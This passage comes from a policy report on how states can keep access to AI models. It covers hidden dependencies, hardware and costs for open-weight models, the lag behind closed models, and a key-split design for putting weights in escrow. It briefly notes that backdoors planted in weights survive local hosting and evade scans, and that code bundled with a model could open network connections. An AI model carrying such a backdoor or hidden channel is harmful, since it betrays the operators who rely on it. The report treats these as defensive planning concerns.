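4. On a duplicate system without real data, set the clock forward a year. Licences and certificates that would have expired by then should fail at once.
5. Wipe a server and rebuild it using only files stored in the country.
6. Take out a working chip and have the state's own technicians replace it from stock.

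The clock test will not work if the system takes its time from tamper-resistant hardware. In that case the state needs a list of expiry dates from the supplier, and can confirm them only by waiting.

| Dependency | What fails without it | What reveals it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check | The model refuses to start | Restart and clock test | A licence without an expiry date |
| Encryption key | The weights stay unreadable | Restart with the link cut | A key server in the state's building |
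| Updates | Known flaws stay open | Installing a patch offline | Access to source code, or open-source software |
| Support staff | Faults last longer | Locking out the supplier's staff | Trained local engineers |
| Drivers, the programs that control the chips | A rebuilt server cannot use its chips | Rebuilding from local files | Archived installers |
| Chips and spare parts | Capacity falls as parts break | Replacing a part from stock | Spares bought in advance |

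Even a state that passes all these tests probably depends on imported chips. Export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Chips already delivered keep working after an embargo, so the state can work out how many spares it needs. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, an installation with 64 of them will lose about three a year on average. It needs six spares for a 95 per cent chance of lasting one year without deliveries, and 15 for the same chance of lasting three years. The 5 per cent is an assumption, which a state should replace with the failure rate in its own records.

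Open weights give the buyer some choice of chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei supports the new model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. A state could run the same weights on both American and Chinese chips, so no single government could stop deliveries of both. It would need more chips if it used Huawei's, since DeepSeek's founder estimates that four of them match one from Nvidia. It would also take a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules.

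### How much hardware a large model needs

A model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, takes up *N* × *b*/8 bytes. A trillion parameters need 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each and 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits. The chips also need working memory for conversations in progress, which grows with the number of users and the length of their documents.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3, so the formula gives 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, puts the download at about 1,560 GB. The download is larger mainly because the 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor to each small block of weights, and because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits.

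For each token, the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or 3.7 per cent. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters and all of them have to stay loaded.

Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* compares the model's memory needs with the capacity of Nvidia's servers, which usually hold eight chips. Eight B200 chips have 1,536 GB of memory in total, slightly too little for the weights alone. Eight of the newer B300 chips have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 740 GB for everything else. The state therefore needs at least one B300 server or two B200 servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also describes the model as barely fitting on one B300 server, and lists eight of AMD's MI355X chips as an alternative. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips so that K3 can serve many people well, but the model can start on fewer.

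Relying on one server also risks outages. If each of its eight chips has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will fail, and a single failure can stop the model until somebody replaces the part. A ministry that needs the model every day should have at least two servers.

Smaller models need much less memory. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would need roughly 400 GB, which fits on two B300 chips.

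### Cost and number of users

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At those prices, one eight-chip server costs $158,000 to $210,000 a year, and 64 chips cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million. Renting from a foreign cloud would defeat the purpose of running the model on national soil, so these prices are only a guide to what owning the machines might cost. If a server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, owning it costs $125,000 a year, plus perhaps $20,000 for electricity.

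Staff would cost more than the first server. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, whether they look after eight chips or 800. This is a good reason for ministries to share one installation.

SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, when each user received 50 tokens a second. Eight chips would then process about 48,700 tokens a second. They would serve fewer than the nearly 1,000 simultaneous users that dividing by 50 suggests, because users receive only the tokens the model writes. The test replays sessions with coding agents, which reread long histories at every step, mostly from stored intermediate results.

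SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* counts sessions directly. A B300 system handled about nine at once at roughly the same speed, and two at the fastest of the three speeds compared. GB300, an Nvidia system that links up to 72 chips, handled about 63 sessions at the slowest speed and cost about a quarter less per token.

Suppose a government has 10,000 officials who use coding agents or similar tools, and 5 per cent of them have a request running at the busiest moment. Those 500 sessions would need 56 B300 servers, at nine sessions per server. Renting them at the prices above would cost $9 million to $12 million a year. Officials who ask short questions would need far fewer servers, because short conversations take less working memory. These measurements are for K3, but K3.1 Pro is the same size, so its hardware needs should be similar. The state should still repeat the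 measurements with its own work before it buys anything.

The machines cost the same whether or not anyone is using them. An office that works 40 hours a week leaves them idle for about three-quarters of the time, while API customers pay only for the tokens they use. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for K3.1 Pro, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. A ministry with light use will therefore pay much more to run the model on its own machines than to use the API, and the extra money pays for continuity. It can recover some of the difference by giving the machines overnight work, such as sorting archives.

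### What holding the weights settles

A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is assured of continued access to that version, and can run the white-box checks described earlier whenever it likes. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign closed ones, though it still counts as dependence.

Holding the weights does not prove that the model is free of planted behaviour. A backdoor in the weights works just as well on a ministry's own server, and weight scans cannot rule one out in a model this large. The supplier's training records would help, but Nvidia lists the size, collection and labelling of K3's training data as undisclosed. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that open weights move the opacity from the vendor relationship into the model itself. That fairly describes what remains hidden, but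 the state still benefits because it can isolate a model on its own machines, which it cannot do with a vendor.

Isolation matters partly because the download contains more than weights. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page include a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's machine. This code could open a network connection, which a file of weights cannot do by itself. It is ordinary source code that a programmer can read. The state should review it, store a hash of the approved version, and run the model on a network with no outside connection.

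Holding the weights also makes the state responsible for repairs. When somebody finds a flaw in the serving software, state engineers have to install the patch, probably quite often for a new model. At K3's launch, vLLM's support for it relied on several pre-release components. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the engineers have to write a filter or fine-tune the model themselves, then repeat their tests on the altered version.

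### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure how far an open model trails closed models by the age of the closed models it matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For AI abilities in general, AISI cited outside estimates of four to eight months in December 2025. America's CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier.

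A gap in months is a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild entire programs, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 per cent and the best closed model 65.0, according to the Korean summary. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that models answer without tools, the corresponding scores were 39.4 and 65.8. In Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open models and 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

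ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business work, so buyers will choose on price. This is plausible for summarising letters, but a state can measure how much extra work the gap between open and closed models creates on its own tasks. Suppose a closed model handles 95 per cent of a tax office's letters correctly and an open one handles 92 per cent. With 20,000 letters a day, the open model makes 600 more mistakes, and if each takes ten minutes to correct, the office needs 100 more staff hours a day.

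If the office normally uses the closed model and keeps the open one as a fallback, it loses staff time only during a cut-off. It would then lose 1,800 staff hours in an 18-day suspension, which is far less harmful than having no model. The case for this arrangement is weaker in cyber defence, where attackers may have newer models.

### Whether open releases will continue

The strongest open models are Chinese, so a state that plans to replace its local copy every year relies on Beijing to keep allowing their release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain why Beijing has allowed it. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and open release lets developers elsewhere help improve their models. It also gives Chinese chip makers models to design for and earns companies trust abroad. A product director at Zhipu said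 that American customers would not accept its API, so the company had to release its models openly to enter that market.

The Chinese government also wants influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards along with them. A state that downloads a model for free may therefore be taking on a kind of obligation.

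Several Chinese experts now want tiered control of AI models. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic open models should only have to register them. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

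None of this had become law by August. But the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and the state broadcaster was using one of its accounts to explain the tiered approach to the public. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so any limits agreed by then did not prevent the release of a model that size. This is reassuring about the present policy, but it is weak evidence of what the policy will be next year.

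Companies may also stop publishing model weights for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published the weights of most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full while its managers cared more about API revenue.

A developer can also remove some of a model's abilities before publishing its weights. Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to release the weights, and the model's score on the company's test of writing attacks fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. This makes the model less useful to criminals, but also to a government that wants to find flaws in its own networks.

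Washington could make Chinese models harder for other states to use even if Beijing keeps allowing their release. According to Cheung and Wang, the American debate had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin by July 2026. ORF Middle East expects states that adopt Chinese models widely to face the kind of American scrutiny that Huawei's customers did. A state that runs a Chinese model on American chips could come under pressure from both governments.

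Neither government can take back a copy in a state's archive. K3.1 Pro fits on a single two-terabyte disk, so even a state that cannot yet afford the servers can keep the weights. It should store the matching serving software, drivers and licence with them, because the weights are useless without a program that can load them. It should also rent or borrow a server once to check that the archived model starts without an outside connection. If open releases ended, the archived model would fall steadily further behind the frontier, but the state would still have a working model while it looked for a replacement.

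## Depositing model weights in escrow

A state can keep a copy of an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the supplier to provide a copy of a closed one. Weight escrow is a possible compromise, in which the supplier deposits the model's weights with a third party, who releases them to the importing state if agreed conditions are met. Businesses have long used the same arrangement for ordinary software.

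### How software escrow works

A business that licenses software normally receives the compiled binary without the source code, so its engineers cannot repair the program if the developer goes bankrupt. Under an escrow agreement, the developer deposits the source code with a neutral company, the escrow agent, which passes it to the customer after a release event. Out-Law (2010), a law firm's news service, lists four release events in the standard contract of NCC Group, a large British agent: the developer goes out of business, stops trading, fails to maintain the software, or sells it to a company that does not take over the escrow obligations.

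The developer also has to renew the deposit. Under the typical terms given in Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software source code escrow agreements*, the developer does this every 60 days for custom software under development and at each new release for software already in use.

An escrow agent that never examines a deposit may be storing the wrong files. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* describes five levels of testing, and the last column of the table lists what each might mean for an AI model.

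| Level | What the agent checks for software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| File list | The files are readable and free of viruses, and the agent has any decryption keys | The file decrypts and its hash matches |
| Inventory | Build instructions, compilers and other required software | Serving code and a list of the chips needed |
| Compile | The agent can rebuild the program from the deposit | The weights load on a clean machine |
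| Binary comparison | The rebuilt program matches the one the customer runs | The hash matches that of the model in service |
| Full usability | The program passes test scripts in a copy of its working environment | The model answers test questions as the live service does |

According to Iron Mountain's *Enterprise escrow best practices report*, over 76 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete, and compiling them required more help from the developer. Iron Mountain sold this testing, and customers may have chosen it for the deposits that worried them most, so the share of all deposits that are incomplete could be lower.

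Software escrow agents rarely release the code they hold. NCC Group told Out-Law in 2008 that it released code no more than about 50 times a year under 8,000 agreements, or 0.6 per cent of them. Releases rose by 150 per cent in the recession of 2009, which would make about 125, or 1.6 per cent. There seems to be no newer public count of releases, and no count at all of how often customers got the released software working. Iron Mountain's *IDG research* describes a publisher that kept a product going after its developer ran out of money, but the publisher also hired engineers from the failed company. A state that received a frontier model might also need some of the supplier's engineers.

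A deposit can be useful even if nobody ever opens it. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, says that customers often see escrow as leverage when they are unhappy with a developer's support. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argued instead that escrow may be unnecessary because deposits are rarely released.

A disputed release can take a long time. Iron Mountain says it does not judge who is right and generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. Frost Brown Todd's *What is a source code escrow and when do I need one* reports, from its author's experience as a lawyer, that failing developers very often agree to a release. A supplier under a government order might also want to agree, but the order could forbid it.

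Raymond explains that American law can invalidate a software escrow clause that releases the code when the developer files for bankruptcy. Lawyers therefore advised customers to tie the release to an observable failure instead, such as the developer no longer maintaining the software. This is good advice for weight escrow too, because it is much easier to establish that a service has stopped than to establish why.

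### Microsoft's European commitments

The closest working precedent for a government customer is a set of promises that Microsoft made in April 2025. Microsoft pledged to fight shutdown orders in court and, if a court still required a suspension, to have European partners keep the services running. To make this possible, it said it would store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give the partners legal rights to use them.

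Some of this now exists. In a list apparently from November 2025, Microsoft says it has written its resilience commitments into all relevant government contracts and set up a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres. *One year on*, a progress report by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), describes the pledge to fight shutdown orders as legally binding.

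Microsoft also signed an agreement in November 2025 with Delos, SAP's cloud company for German public authorities. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) says the agreement is meant to ensure continuity if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos gets legal rights to use the cloud code it needs in an emergency.

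Arvato Systems, Delos's operations partner, doubts how well this would work. Its *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement "a theoretical safeguard". Delos offers only some of Microsoft's services, and a government probably couldn't move everything across unless its existing cloud stayed available long enough. Arvato would gain business from such a move, which makes its doubts more convincing.

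There is less evidence of the Swiss repository. Microsoft does not list it among the commitments it has carried out. In February 2026 the company still wrote on its Swiss website, "We will store back-up copies", and it did not mention the repository in its progress report that April. Microsoft may have built the repository and kept quiet for security reasons, but outsiders cannot check whether it exists, how recent its code is, or whether anyone has rebuilt a service from it. A government can read its own contract with Microsoft, and qualified authorities can read source code at the company's transparency centres, but they would not learn these things from either.

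Microsoft has not said that the repository includes AI models. Its promise covers "our code", and The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans amid fears of weaponisation* pointed out that the company did not specify which code. Many models on Microsoft's cloud belong to other companies, so it might need their consent to deposit them.

A search of public sources found no frontier supplier that has agreed to place its model weights in escrow for a state. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it keeps them itself. Some commercial escrow agents offer the service. Escode's *What is software escrow* describes "AI escrow" for weights and training settings, and Codekeeper's *AI escrow* offers daily deposits, monthly checks and test rebuilds. Neither firm is publicly known to hold a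 frontier model for a government.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related proposal in which a US-led allied partnership would train a model and could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Those bodies would serve the model domestically from the start, rather than waiting for the weights to be released from escrow.

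### How weight escrow could work

This design is an illustration and does not describe an existing system:

1. The supplier packages the weights with everything needed to run them, and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. The supplier encrypts the package with a random key. It gives one copy of the encrypted file to the importing state and others to archives in two more countries.
3. It splits the key into five shares and gives one to each of five custodians. Any three can rebuild the key together, but two cannot.
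4. Three custodians send their shares to a sealed test machine, which decrypts the package in protected memory, checks the hash, and answers test questions that the supplier has not seen.
5. The state puts the same questions to the live service and compares the two sets of answers statistically. The test machine then erases the key and the weights.
6. The supplier makes a new deposit, with a new key and a new test, whenever it releases a major model.
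7. After a release event, three custodians send their shares to a machine reserved for the purpose, and the state's services connect to it.

The test in steps 4 and 5 is essential because a hash shows only that a file has not changed. A supplier could deposit a weaker model, or a file of random numbers, and publish a correct hash of it.

The deposit would also provide a trusted copy for identity tests of a closed model, which otherwise lack one. If the supplier agreed, the sealed machine could scan the weights for backdoors too.

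The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method of splitting a key in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The supplier picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 3, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The five custodians receive the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these points determine the whole curve, including its value at zero, which is the key. The first three give 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points are not enough, because many such curves pass through both and have different values at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so that any two values reveal nothing about the key.

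If each custodian has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its share stolen, the chance that thieves get at least three shares is about 0.1 per cent. If each custodian has an independent 20 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to help when the state needs the model, the release fails about 6 per cent of the time.

However, custodians' refusals would probably not be independent. A government with power over three custodians could block a release or order the three to open the deposit. No government should therefore have power over more than two, counting the supplier. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on splitting the keys to people's identities in China, warns that key holders appointed by the state are only as independent as its institutions, regardless of the mathematics. Basing a custodian in a neutral country does not guarantee its independence either. Crypto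 AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, was for years secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence.

### What has to accompany the weights

The weights would be useless on their own. The package, and the contract around it, would have to include at least these items:

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Serving code | No program can load and run the weights |
| Tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
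| System prompts | The model behaves differently from the one the state tested |
| Safety filters | Harmful requests that the live service would block get through |
| Licence | The state can run the model but has no right to |
| Reserved chips | The state has to buy hardware during the crisis |

The licence should take effect automatically when the weights are released from escrow, and specify whether contractors may use the model and whether the state may fine-tune it. If the supplier runs its model on chips it does not sell, the deposit also needs to include a version of the model that runs on chips the state can buy.

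The supplier would have to disclose how much hardware the model needs, which many suppliers keep secret. The state could run its open-weight fallback on the reserved chips rather than leave them idle for years, then switch to the escrowed model after its weights are released from escrow.

### Deciding that access has ended

The usual release events would not have covered the order of June 2026, because Anthropic was solvent, still trading and still maintaining its products. A state would need conditions written for the purpose:

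| Release event | How custodians could confirm it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state's accounts cannot reach the model for 72 hours | Automatic requests from several networks | The state could block its own connection |
| A government forbids the supplier to serve the state | A published order or a notice from the supplier | The order might be secret |
| The supplier retires the model without an equivalent | The supplier's announcement and test results | The parties may disagree about what is equivalent |
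| The supplier serves a weaker model under the same name | Identity tests against the deposit | The evidence is statistical, so the supplier can dispute it |

The first condition is the most useful because nobody has to prove a motive. Seventy-two hours is long enough to exclude most ordinary outages, though an emergency service would still need a fallback for those three days.

Neither the supplier nor the state should decide alone whether to release the weights, because the supplier could refuse every request and the state could falsely claim a cut-off to get them. Escrow agents normally give the supplier time to object. Escode's *Release conditions management* describes written notice, a response window, and then approval or a dispute. If that window lasted 20 days, the 18-day suspension in June would have ended before the window closed.

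SCL's *Investing in business continuity* advises customers to give the supplier as little opportunity as possible to challenge a release. A state could ask that the custodians release the model after 72 hours unless an on-call arbitrator finds that the service is still working. Any argument about compensation would come afterwards. The supplier is more likely to accept this if the model runs only on a sealed machine that erases it when normal service returns, because a mistaken release would then do little damage.

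### Whether the supplier's government could stop it

An American supplier might need the US government's permission to make the deposit. As Rozenshtein argued about the June order, export controls fit weights more clearly than they fit remote use. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have required licences for many exports of the most advanced closed weights. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but it could write another or impose a licence requirement on a single supplier by letter.

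Encryption may not avoid the problem. Since 2016, American export rules have generally not counted sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is strongly encrypted from end to end. One condition is that no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The five custodians are third parties, although no two of them together can decrypt anything. It is unclear how the Commerce Department would treat them. The rules also require permission to hand over a key if handing over the technology itself would require it. The custodians might therefore need an American licence just as Washington was cutting the state off.

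American law can still reach a deposit kept in another country. American export rules have already stopped foreign manufacturers from supplying Huawei. A Swiss custodian that released the weights against an American order could face penalties or lose access to dollar payments, even if Swiss law allowed the release.

The supplier could ask for a licence that covers both the deposit and any later release. Washington could revoke that licence, but if the state already held the encrypted file and three custodians outside American control held shares of the key, revocation might not prevent a release. Washington could then only punish the people involved. The importing state wants this protection against revocation, but it also gives Washington a strong reason to refuse the licence in the first place.

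*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a different use of escrow, in which the United States would deposit money, chips or other assets to guarantee its own promises. One difficulty it identifies is that a United States with powerful AI might be able to steal the assets back. Encrypted weights are easier to protect in one respect, since the state can keep many copies of the file, but the custodians' shares of the decryption key would still be vulnerable to theft or sabotage.

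The technology used to release models from escrow could also be used to withhold them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can use the model outside approved machines unless an oversight body grants a key. An importing state should therefore ask who appoints the custodians.

Weight escrow would work best when the supplier's government does not object to the release, for example after a bankruptcy, a commercial decision to leave the country, or sanctions imposed by a third government. It is much less dependable against an order like the one in June, the risk that worries importing states most.

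### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Countries that import AI have no reserve like the one for countries that import nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, owns a stock of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The stock arrived in late 2019 and is enough to fuel one large reactor. Governments and a private foundation gave about $150 million for the project.

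A state can buy from the reserve if it meets criteria that the IAEA's board set in advance. Exceptional circumstances must have interrupted the fuel supply to a power plant, and the state must be unable to get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved problems under that agreement. The agency's director general decides whether the state qualifies, and the state pays the market price. No state is known to have used the reserve, so nobody has tested how quickly it would work in a political crisis.

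The criteria do not require the IAEA to decide who was at fault for the interruption. A weight reserve could do the same and add a security inspection of the machines that would run the model. An international body might be harder to pressure than a private escrow agent.

The IAEA bought the uranium for its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, but no frontier supplier has offered to sell its weights on such terms. A reactor also uses up its fuel, while a state could copy a released model indefinitely unless the hardware prevented it. Even the fuel bank depends on Kazakhstan's neighbours, because the country is landlocked and the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

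The United States paid about a third of the fuel bank's cost because countries with assured supplies have less reason to enrich uranium themselves. It might likewise support a weight reserve if that made its allies less likely to turn to Chinese models.

### What suppliers would object to

The most serious objection to escrow is that the weights could be stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting weights from the best attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security, and says that even the most advanced protected-memory systems rely on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it has a flaw. An encrypted file adds little risk while the key is split, but the risk rises during a test or after a release. The importing state could itself steal the weights, since it would have physical access to a machine in its own building.

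One answer is to put the reserved machine in a third country under joint guard and give the state only a connection to it. The state would have the right to run the model but could not copy it. However, it would then depend on the host country and on a network link that could fail in a war.

Suppliers would also worry that someone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model. Sealed hardware can keep the filters in place and prevent fine-tuning, but filters need updating when people find ways around them, and an export order might forbid the supplier to help. The supplier could reduce the danger by depositing a version with weaker hacking abilities, as Moonshot did when it published K3.1 Pro.

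A deposit could also expose trade secrets, since the weights reveal a model's structure and the serving code may show how the supplier keeps its costs down. Sealed hardware would reduce this risk too. If the supplier deposited only older models, a leak would do it less harm, but the state would get less protection.

Liability is easier to settle, because the state can accept responsibility for what the model does after a release and agree to compensate the supplier for claims by others. But no contract can protect the supplier's managers from prosecution at home for an illegal export, so they would probably insist on an export licence before making any deposit.

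A supplier could refuse escrow even if all of these questions had good answers. Raymond observes that developers are most likely to have to accept escrow when they are small and want a large customer. With frontier AI, the supplier is usually the stronger party. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments use their economic leverage to obtain enforceable guarantees of continuity and a right to buy a fallback.

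### How quickly a deposit loses its value

Leicht argues that states cannot stockpile AI capability. Depositing model weights in escrow is an attempt to do so, but the weights go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by November, so a deposit renewed once a year could easily be a version behind.

A state can estimate how old its deposited model will be if access is cut off. If the supplier deposits models *L* months after release and renews the deposit every *R* months, the model will be between *L* and *L* + *R* months old, and *L* + *R*/2 on average. This assumes that the supplier has a new model ready for each renewal.

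The deposited model also has to be better than the models anyone can download. If the best open model is six months behind the best closed models, which is within the range of the estimates given earlier, a deposit more than six months old offers no advantage in ability.

| Model deposited | Renewal | Average age at cut-off | Greatest age | Average lead over open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | Every 2 months | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
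| Newest | Every 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Six months old | Every 3 months | 7.5 months | 9 months | None |
| A year old | Every 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | None |

A deposited model's lead over open models also shrinks during a cut-off, because new open models keep appearing. A model that starts five months ahead would lose its advantage after about five months if open models kept improving at the same rate.

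Suppliers have less to lose from depositing an older model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. By that measure, a model that cost $400 million in computing to train would cost about $50 million to match two years later. Suppliers might therefore agree to deposit older models, but those models are worth less to the state for the same reason.

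Frequent renewal need not cost much in hardware. At the rental prices given earlier, a day on an eight-chip server costs less than $600, though a large closed model might need several servers. Most of the money would go to staff, lawyers and the custodians' security. If a state wants the best available fallback, renewing the deposit at every major release, or every two to three months, seems reasonable. The custodians should keep the previous deposit until the new one has passed its test.

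An older deposit can still be worth having if the state's services rely on that particular model, because staff would not have to rewrite prompts or repeat their tests during a crisis. The deposit would also be useful if China stopped publishing its best models. Otherwise, a state whose supplier offers only models more than six months old would do better to spend the money on running an open model.
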